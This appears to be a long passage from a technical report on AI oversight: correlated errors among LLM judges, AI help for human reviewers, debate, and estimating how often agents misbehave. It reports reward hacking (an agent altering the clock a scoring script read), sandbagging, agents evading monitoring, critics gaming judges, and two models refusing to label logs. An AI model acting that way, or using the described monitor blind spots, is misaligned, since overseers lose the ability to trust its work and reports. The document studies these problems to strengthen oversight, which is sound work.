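*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found shared errors on a much larger scale. It compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is more plausible than the others, which would mislead even models with little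 else in common.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Choosing the most accurate evaluators may therefore mean choosing the ones whose remaining errors are most likely to overlap.

To measure such overlap fairly, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure called CAPA. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

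CAPA = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is how often the two models choose the same option, and C is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would do so. With accuracies a and b and k options per question,

C = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, C is about 65%. If they choose the same option 75% of the time, CAPA is 0.28. A value of 0 means they agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also captures how confident the models are. Unlike the error correlation r, CAPA does not count two different wrong answers as a shared error.

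Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the questions were multiple-choice, so the trend may not hold for current evaluators on open-ended work. If it does, better evaluators will share fewer errors, but a second evaluator will catch a smaller share of the first one's misses. For example, if two evaluators each miss 20% of false claims and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 8.8% of all false claims, and the second catches 56% of the first one's misses. If each improves to missing 10% but the correlation rises to 0.5, both accept 5.5%, and the second catches 45% of the first one's misses.

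### How shared errors distort scores

Shared errors also affect the scores a judge gives to other models. Roytburg and colleagues looked for judges that favour their own answers, and Goel and colleagues tested whether judges also favour similar models. They had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B (51% against 41%) when the two took the questions in multiple-choice form.

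Kim and colleagues studied a simpler kind of judge, which treats its own answers as the answer key. Such judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. An invented example shows why. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answers correctly | 60 | 90 |
| Correct answers that match the judge's | 57 | 78 |
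| Questions on which it and the judge are both wrong | 17 | 8 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 10 | 5 |
| Score from the judge | 67 | 83 |

The weaker model gains ten points from mistakes it shares with the judge. The stronger model gains only five from shared mistakes and loses 12 on questions it got right and the judge got wrong. The measured gap between the models is 16 points, when the true gap is 30. An evaluator that examines the work instead of comparing final answers may do better, but it has the same difficulty when it can't follow a solution to a problem it would have got wrong itself.

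### A judge built on a different design

A second evaluator that works differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this in September and October 2026. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, while an LLM judge reasons before it answers. The study compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges on graded work such as essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

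The researchers took each decision model's 84 most confident errors and looked at the LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

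Some of the repeated errors may not be errors. Of Jev's 84 items, 72 had several human raters, and the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of those. The judges may have agreed on a defensible reading that differed from the human label.

The study also simulated a common way to combine evaluators, in which a cheap one passes its uncertain verdicts to a more expensive one. This often cut costs, but when the expensive judges came from the same price tier as those in the main test, it never raised accuracy by more than 2.7 points over the best single judge. The cheap evaluator doesn't pass on its confident errors, so the expensive one can't correct them, and the LLM judges would usually have repeated them anyway.

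### Panels of judges

Developers often go beyond two evaluators and take a majority vote of several. A simple formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. If n judges' errors have the same variance v and an average correlation r, the variance of their average error is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent judges it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

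*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this to nine judges from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the judges chose the better of two answers, the average correlation between their errors was 0.44, so together they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent votes. Adding judges would hardly help, because m approaches 1/r as n grows. Even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes.

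Kohli's main test used 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges together gave only as much information as 2.2 independent votes. They all agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

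Several obvious remedies failed. Using only one judge per company left 1.9 effective votes, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Giving more weight to better judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. The panel did about as well as its best member on one of the four sets of questions and 2.5 to 6.5 points worse on the other three. But a developer without labels can't identify the best member, so a panel still protects against picking a poor judge.

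The main test treated majority opinions as the correct answers, and some questions were ambiguous. But when Kohli looked only at questions on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth just 2.7 votes.

A consistency test can also overrate a panel. In SAGE, panels of three judges contradicted themselves 2% to 13% less often across the two orders than their best members did. Voting removes some of each judge's quirks but keeps the errors that most members share, and those errors are consistent. Having copies of one model debate before giving a verdict usually made the verdicts less consistent. With one small model, contradictions on the easy pairs rose from 13% to 33%.

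### Choosing a second evaluator

Since neither a model's company nor its design predicts its errors well, a developer has to measure the overlap. Planted errors make this possible. The developer gives the same planted errors to the current evaluator and to each candidate, and counts the ones that both miss. Suppose the current evaluator misses 5% of them:

| Candidate | Errors it misses | Error correlation with current evaluator | Errors both miss | Share of the current evaluator's misses it catches |
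|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.6 | 3.1% | 38% |
| B | 10% | 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| C | 20% | 0.1 | 1.9% | 63% |

Candidate C is the least accurate of the three but the most useful as a second check. It must also have an acceptable false-alarm rate, so the developer should include sound work in the test too.

This measure compares candidates only on the errors that the current evaluator misses. If it misses 5% of errors, a developer has to plant 1,000 to get 50 misses, and the last column would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A developer who keeps a collection of errors that the current evaluator has missed can save effort by testing the candidates on those directly. The usual limitation of planted errors applies here too, because two evaluators may miss more of the same errors among those that nobody thought to plant.

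Giving an evaluator better information may help more than replacing it with a different model. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small models from different companies on false claims, which were created by changing a number or a name in true ones. When the models relied on memory, all three accepted the same false claim more often than if their errors had been independent, by a factor of 3.1 for changed numbers and 18.1 for changed names. When the models also received a trusted reference text, they never all accepted the same false claim.

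That was the best case, because the references were reliable and relevant. With text from an ordinary search, the models still accepted fewer false claims than before, but they also accepted fewer true ones. A hard-to-supervise task may have no reference text to supply. The second evaluator could still receive something the first one lacks, such as the raw data behind a paper's tables or the ability to rerun the paper's code. A person may also be a better second evaluator than another model, since people and models tend to miss different things.

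Whatever the choice, the developer should also check items on which the evaluators agree. Zhou and Lin recommend first testing a panel of evaluators on planted errors and, if its members miss too many of the same ones, using a reference to check every claim that the majority accepts. If checking every claim is impractical, the evaluators' confidence can help decide which accepted claims to check first. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes had both accepted and ranked them by how close the less confident probe had come to rejecting each one. Of the 10% that came closest, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both had accepted. This ranking needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, but it puts false claims that both probes confidently accept at the bottom of the list.

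## Giving human reviewers AI help

AI help may let reviewers catch more errors, but it may also pass the model's mistakes on to them. They would then miss the same errors as the evaluator they are checking, and add little as a second check.

### Why a flaw is easier to check than to find

A reviewer may have to examine all of a long piece of work to find a flaw, but only the disputed part to check an alleged one. If a derivation has 200 steps and each takes three minutes to check, finding the one bad step can take ten hours. Confirming that step 140 is bad takes three minutes, if that step can be understood without the others.

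*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. A model that reviews the code claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model that wrote the code defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewing model then disputes one step, which calls a library, and the coding model cites the library's documentation. The reviewing model replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A person can settle the argument by checking which version the production system runs, without understanding the rest of the code.

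The example works because the dispute depends on one fact that anyone can look up. Many faults can't be checked this way. If a model's objection is that a set of experiments doesn't support a conclusion about a future AI system, a reviewer who couldn't judge the experiments may not be able to judge the objection either. And a reviewer who has correctly dismissed every alleged flaw still doesn't know that the work is sound.

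### Written critiques

The most direct form of help is a critic, a model that reads the work and lists possible faults for the reviewer to check. This works only if the critic finds faults that the evaluator missed and the reviewer can tell real faults from invented ones.

Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for code with CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI. Such critics could also report problems that didn't exist, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) write in *Human-AI Complementarity* that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

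An AI critic's invented flaws matter most when real flaws are rare. Suppose an evaluator has accepted 1,000 pieces of work, 50 of them faulty. The critic names the real fault in 30 of the 50 and invents a fault in 95 of the 950 sound pieces, so about three quarters of its 125 critiques are wrong. A reviewer who judges 80% of critiques correctly will catch 24 faulty pieces and reject 19 sound ones. That is a good result for reading 125 critiques, but a reviewer who assumes that pieces without a critique are sound will never look at the other 20 faulty pieces.

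Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps, using AI models as the judges. A strong model answered programming problems and visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those pairings, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than when it read only the strong model's defence of its answer, and the judge rejected hardly any more of the right answers.

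In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked much less itself once it had a critique to read, and took the critic's opinion as evidence instead of verifying it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and people may behave differently, but a developer can test both conditions on human reviewers. The first test compares how well the critic and unaided reviewers find planted errors. The second gives reviewers some critiques with invented flaws and counts how many they reject.

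### Candidate answers

Another approach is to show reviewers several possible answers, with a short reason for each, and let them choose. This is meant to get reviewers to compare answers rather than accept the first one.

As with unaided reviewers, overall accuracy can hide a low catch rate. If the AI is right on a share a of items, and people are right on a share r of those and a share w of the rest, then

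people's overall accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

For a reviewer of pass-or-fail verdicts, w is the catch rate. Suppose an evaluator is right 80% of the time, and AI help raises r from 80% to 92% but lowers w from 40% to 20%. The reviewer's overall accuracy rises from 72% to about 78%, but the reviewer catches half as many of the evaluator's errors.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of AI help with no help in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deceptive messages from an AI, and deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's. With the first kind of help, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet,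 in random order and without the model's confidence in them. With the second, Gemini split each item into subtasks.

| Help | People's overall accuracy | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

With AI help, overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Unaided raters were right on about 500 of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 280 for raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers. On detailed plans that a robot should have refused, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

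Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deceptive messages and 16% on a test of which reply a user had preferred. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet favoured, so its reasons probably swayed them.

One item shows how a plausible reason can mislead. A user had asked about the bad effects of music, and raters had to say which of two replies the user preferred. Both made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. The raters couldn't see the earlier conversation. The user preferred the reply that mentioned the film, and all three unaided raters chose it. Sonnet's explanation described the question about the film as out of place, Gemini's subtasks treated it as made up, and all six raters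 who had help chose the other reply.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't show what the help caused. They collected the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so different kinds of people may have ended up in each. They also tested each form of help with only one model, so they can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The differences in accuracy also varied widely by type of question. Accuracy was more than 30 points higher with either form of help on questions about when people should treat groups differently, but 26 points lower with candidate answers on factual questions. Sonnet had web search when it answered the factual questions itself, but not when it helped the raters.

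AI help did less damage in an earlier test. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on items where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and did not change reliably where it was wrong. The help may have done less damage because unaided accuracy on these items was so low that people had few correct judgements to lose.

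### Subtasks

A model can also divide a hard question into smaller ones, answer those it is confident about and leave the rest to a person. It then combines the answers. This assumes that the smaller questions are easier to judge than the whole and that correct answers to them produce a correct answer to the whole question.

Xu and colleagues' model split each item into about nine subtasks and passed a fifth of them to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions, but fell by about 42 on graduate-level science. On three tests of deception by an AI, accuracy was zero. The percentages are rough because the test covered only the items on which the model was least confident, about ten from each deception dataset, but the cause of the failure on deception is clear. The model divided up the topic of each conversation and left out the question the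 reviewer had to answer. For example, it turned a conversation about gardening into a set of questions about gardening, none of them about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

In Shi and colleagues' version, the model states the overall question and explains how each subtask relates to it. On one of the same deception datasets, raters with subtasks were right about 72% of the time, compared with about 61% for unaided raters. The two studies used different models and items, so the better instructions may not fully explain their different results.

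Shi and colleagues found another problem on questions about cultural knowledge. People were supposed to supply the judgements that Gemini couldn't make, but it had already filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks, and in most sessions it left none blank. People mostly reviewed these answers, which could lead them to defer to the model as they would to a finished verdict. Having the model fill in fewer answers would test whether the prefilled answers caused the problem. Even then, some subtasks may need as much judgement as the original question.

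### Retrieved evidence

A model can search for relevant sources and show the reviewer quotations and links without showing its own reasoning or verdict. This works only if the sources contain what the reviewer needs and the reviewer can evaluate them.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared this with more explicit kinds of help. They built an AI fact-checker and ran it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. They focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or less and it was right only about 60% of the time. Ten separate groups of online raters then judged sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. All the raters could do their own research online.

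Showing raters search results with selected quotations worked best. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, raters with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. On sentences the AI had misjudged, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Every other form of help either failed to raise accuracy where the AI was right or showed some sign of lowering it where the AI was wrong.

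When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right, which was higher than with evidence alone. Where the AI was wrong, they were much less accurate than unaided raters. Adding the AI's confidence didn't prevent this drop, even though the confidence figures were fairly accurate and raters had several warnings that the AI could be mistaken. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, so average accuracy was not reliably better than without help.

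On the difficult sentences in a later round with the same pool of raters, evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy. Unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, probably through practice. Evidence from a model can also mislead without a verdict, because the model selects what to quote. It is also of limited use on a hard-to-supervise task if no source settles the question.

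### Choosing which judgements to leave to people

A developer can also have people judge without AI help, have models judge separately, and then choose which answer to use for each item. This works only if people and models make different errors. In Shi and colleagues' data, the error correlation was 0.41 between unaided people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, so a model would agree on a wrong answer less often with a person than with a second model of similar accuracy.

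People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always choosing the right source would give 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. A real selection method, or router, improves on Sonnet alone only if it picks the human answer on more items from the first group than from the second.

Shi and colleagues tested routers on 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, and found almost no gain. Even when they picked the best router for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Most routers relied on confidence, but the models were often confident when wrong. On unsafe robot plans, for example, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that people had judged correctly, and the router kept Sonnet's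 answer.

Routing did work in the fact-checking study, which used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the majority verdict of unaided people when it wasn't. This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and giving the people evidence raised it to 91.3%. The study covered one kind of task, and the AI's confidence came from up to 50 attempts at each sentence. A developer who wants to route verdicts by confidence should first check that the evaluator's errors cluster among its unsure verdicts, because otherwise people will spend their time on the wrong items.

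### Critiques of critiques

In recursive critique, a reviewer who can't judge a critique can ask another model to criticise it, and repeat the process until the dispute is simple enough to settle. This assumes that each critique is easier to judge than what it criticises. The assumption holds in the dispute over the library version, but a reply can also introduce new claims that are just as hard to check.

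Studies with AI judges have had mixed results on whether the extra rounds help. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

A rebuttal may be more useful when a model trains against the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the solver was trained on the correct answers. A still weaker judge was easier to fool, but adding a rebuttal by the solver made up for this.

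The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but also cut some explanations that might have helped. A critic that learns from human reviewers' approval could similarly learn to write critiques that persuade them whether or not the flaw is real.

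### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue opposite sides over several turns before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. To check an evaluator, one model could defend the evaluator's verdict while the other attacks it. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the early experiments on debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. A study led by Zachary Kenton the same year found that debate had no consistent advantage over answering directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from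 debaters quoting useful passages, much as a search tool would.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a deeper problem they found when people debated in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to name the bad step, which leaves the judge with an unrefuted argument. Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem of obfuscated arguments. An honest model could cause the same problem by making a mistake in a very long argument.

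Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reply is prover-estimator debate:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge what remains.

If Bob suspects that there is a flaw somewhere, he can assign low probabilities without finding it. Alice wins only if she can show that a particular probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computation than she uses.

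But the method also lets Bob defeat some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent claims all to be true. If each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely, but if each is 99.9% likely, it is 90% likely. Alice can hardly prove that a claim Bob rates 99% likely is really 99.9% likely. The method therefore guarantees success for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely affect the conclusion. A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem. The proof is about idealised debaters and doesn't show how well real reviewers would do.

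Carro and colleagues tested ordinary debate on people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single model argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The debate result is encouraging, but guessing would give 50%, and participants started below that partly because the researchers had recruited about half of them for their mistaken beliefs about the topic.

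Combining several people's answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the person's confidence after the debate, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer added nothing. Debate helped some AI judges and made others worse.

Debaters can also sway people with style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some versions, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. These devices moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the device had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the devices' average effect is probably smaller.

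In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, a single exchange of opposing arguments didn't help people when the AI was right or harm them when it was wrong. Debate seems to make reviewers defer to the AI less than a one-sided explanation does, but it doesn't reliably help them find the truth.

### Which help to use

When a document, a dataset or a test run can settle the question, reviewers should get that evidence without the evaluator's verdict or reasoning. Critiques suit long work with faults in specific places, such as code or calculations. One short critique that points to the exact location of a fault is a sensible start, preferably from a model that has caught planted errors the evaluator missed. Reviewers also need to check some of the work in which the critic found no faults.

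Subtasks are worth trying when the parts of a task have separate answers, as in a report made up of many factual claims. One subtask should always repeat the original question, and the model should leave the answers blank. Candidate answers are a poor choice for finding an evaluator's errors, even if they raise overall accuracy. Debate makes most sense when there are two clear answers and the dispute can be reduced to something a person can check. Strict word limits and votes from several independent reviewers should make debate safer.

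If no form of help turns the question into one reviewers can check, unaided experts may be the better choice, because help could make them miss some errors they would have caught alone.

A developer can test the help by measuring catch rates as before, with reviewers assigned at random to work with or without it. If each group makes 100 judgements on wrong verdicts, the margin of error is about 12 points, so a fall in the catch rate from 37% to 21% would exceed it. Each item needs the same number of reviewers in both groups. Shi and colleagues at first had more than twice as many people per factual question in the unaided group, which made its majority vote more accurate and reversed the apparent effect of the help. The test is worth repeating after a few months, because help that benefits new reviewers may hold back experienced ones.

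## Estimating the error rate and how many human labels it takes

When faults are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads the logs of 10,000 agent runs, 1% of them faulty, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| | Faulty logs | Sound logs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |

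Only 14% of the flags are correct. At 15 minutes per flag, a reviewer needs 144 hours to find 80 of the 100 faulty logs. The other 20 are not flagged, so nobody reads them.

Rates this low are realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents severely overstated their success in about 2% of sessions and made severe attempts to evade monitoring about as often. At a 2% rate, a quarter of the monitor's flags would be right.

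### AI auditors on labelled logs

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had begun using LLM monitors but had no correct answers to check them against, so it built MALT, a collection of 10,919 logs of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the logs, of which 1,014 were sound and 1,676 showed behaviour that could spoil an evaluation. The two main types of such behaviour were reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs below its ability.

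METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors detected 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Some of the behavior they missed was obvious. One agent, asked to make a program faster, altered the clock that the scoring script read, so each run seemed to take a thousandth of its real time. The monitor gave this log a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and credited the agent with "valid algorithmic optimizations".

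Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in October for the newsletter Free Systems, in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano from METR's study, along with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking, with subtle cases among the misses, and that detection of sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label any of the logs.

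These rates may be higher than they would be in real use. METR found only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, so a measured rate of 87% has a margin of error of about six points. The sandbagging examples mostly came from telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its written reasoning. METR warns that such cases are often obvious and that an agent could be subtler.

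The share of flags that are right also depends on how common misbehaviour is in the logs. Misbehaviour appears in 62% of MALT's reviewed logs. At that rate, 96% of the flags from the monitor in the first example would be right, instead of 14%. METR says that the frequencies in MALT don't show how common the behaviours are outside the dataset.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not feasible where it is important to catch nearly every case. A developer who knows the monitor's two error rates can work back from 575 flags to about 100 faulty logs, but cannot calculate which 20 of the 9,425 unflagged logs are faulty. Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch some of them but also produce more false alarms.

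### Correcting a measured rate

If a share θ of the logs is faulty, the share that the monitor flags will be

observed = θ × detection rate + (1 − θ) × false-alarm rate

Solving for θ gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (observed − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1%, which is correct. But the developer has to know both rates, and a small error in the assumed false alarm rate makes the estimate badly wrong. The table shows the resulting estimates when 1% of logs are faulty and the developer always assumes rates of 80% and 5%.

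| True detection rate | True false-alarm rate | Logs flagged | Estimated share of faulty logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 575 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 6% | 674 | 2.3% |
| 80% | 4% | 476 | −0.3% |
| 70% | 5% | 565 | 0.9% |

If the false alarm rate is one percentage point higher than assumed, there are 99 extra flags, almost as many as there are faulty logs, and the formula counts them as faults. A ten-point error in the detection rate hardly matters here, but it would matter more if faults were common. Developers who measure the detection rate with planted errors will often overestimate it.

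Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely enough takes many reviewed logs. If a monitor flags 5% of MALT's 1,014 reviewed sound logs, the margin of error on that rate is about 1.3 points. After applying the formula, the margin on the estimate is about 1.8 points, so the developer can't tell 1% from zero. Narrowing the estimate's margin to half a point would take nearly 13,000 reviewed sound logs, even if the developer knew everything else exactly.

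Unreviewed logs are a poor substitute for reviewed ones. METR labeled 8,229 of the logs in MALT as sound without checking them, and it expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. A perfect monitor tested on these logs would therefore seem to have a false-alarm rate of about 6%. METR reported its monitors' results only on the reviewed logs.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can also differ between kinds of work. MALT's logs come from test tasks with a definite goal. In ordinary office work, an agent may do more things that look odd but are innocent, and a monitor might flag more of them.

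Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to make the correction steadier when human labels are scarce. They look for the combination of fault rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate that best explains all the data together, instead of measuring the judge's two rates first and then inserting them in the formula. The data include the few items with human labels and the many with only the judge's verdict.

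The human labels also restrict the method to a range of rates. If the judge flagged 16 of 20 answers that people called faulty, the method allows a detection rate between about 67% and 87%. If the judge flagged 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 76% to 83%. The true rate may lie outside the range, so Shen and colleagues accept some bias to get estimates that vary less.

The gains are modest. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. A version that estimates separate rates for answers the judge is more and less confident about lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, mostly when there were few labels. A 30% lower squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller.

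### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can avoid borrowing error rates from another set of items by having people label a random sample of the actual work. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines that sample with the judge's verdicts on everything:

estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the sample

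Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People label a random sample of 400 answers and pass 72%, while the judge passes 80% of the same 400. Human labels average 8 points lower than the judge's, so the estimated pass rate for all 10,000 is 80 − 8 = 72%.

Here the human labels alone would give the same figure, but samples vary by chance. If the 400 answers happened to be a little easier than the rest, people might pass 75% of them and the judge 83%. The human labels alone would then give 75%, but the combined estimate would still be 80 − 8 = 72%, because it uses the judge's higher pass rate on the sample to correct for the easier answers.

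How much this helps depends on how often people and the judge differ. For a large number of items N and a human sample of n, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of the judge's verdicts) / N + (variance of the differences) / n

Suppose people and the judge differ on 12% of the 400 sampled answers, with people failing 40 that the judge passes and passing 8 that it fails. The variance of the differences is 0.12 − 0.08², or about 0.114. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays by chance, is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 for the human labels alone. Reaching 1.7 points without the judge would take about 670 human labels instead of 400.

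If people and the judge disagreed on 25% of answers, the standard error would be 2.5 points, which is larger than if the developer ignored the judge. A common remedy is to multiply the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, which the developer can calculate from the sample. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no other unbiased method is more precise when labels and verdicts are pass or fail and people label a random sample.

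Prediction-powered inference helps little when faults are rare. In the example with 10,000 logs, the monitor's verdict is wrong on 515 of them, five times the number of faulty logs. With 400 human labels, the plain version of the method has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the labels alone. Even with the best weight on the monitor's verdicts, using them reduces the number of human labels needed by only about a tenth.

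### How many labels a judge can save

The most that a judge can save depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the correct ones. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used alone. In the example where people and the judge differ on 12% of answers, ρ² is 0.48. The 400 labels can therefore never be worth more than about 760, however many answers the judge grades.

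Dorner and colleagues' main theorem shows that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers it judges, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. Using the judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

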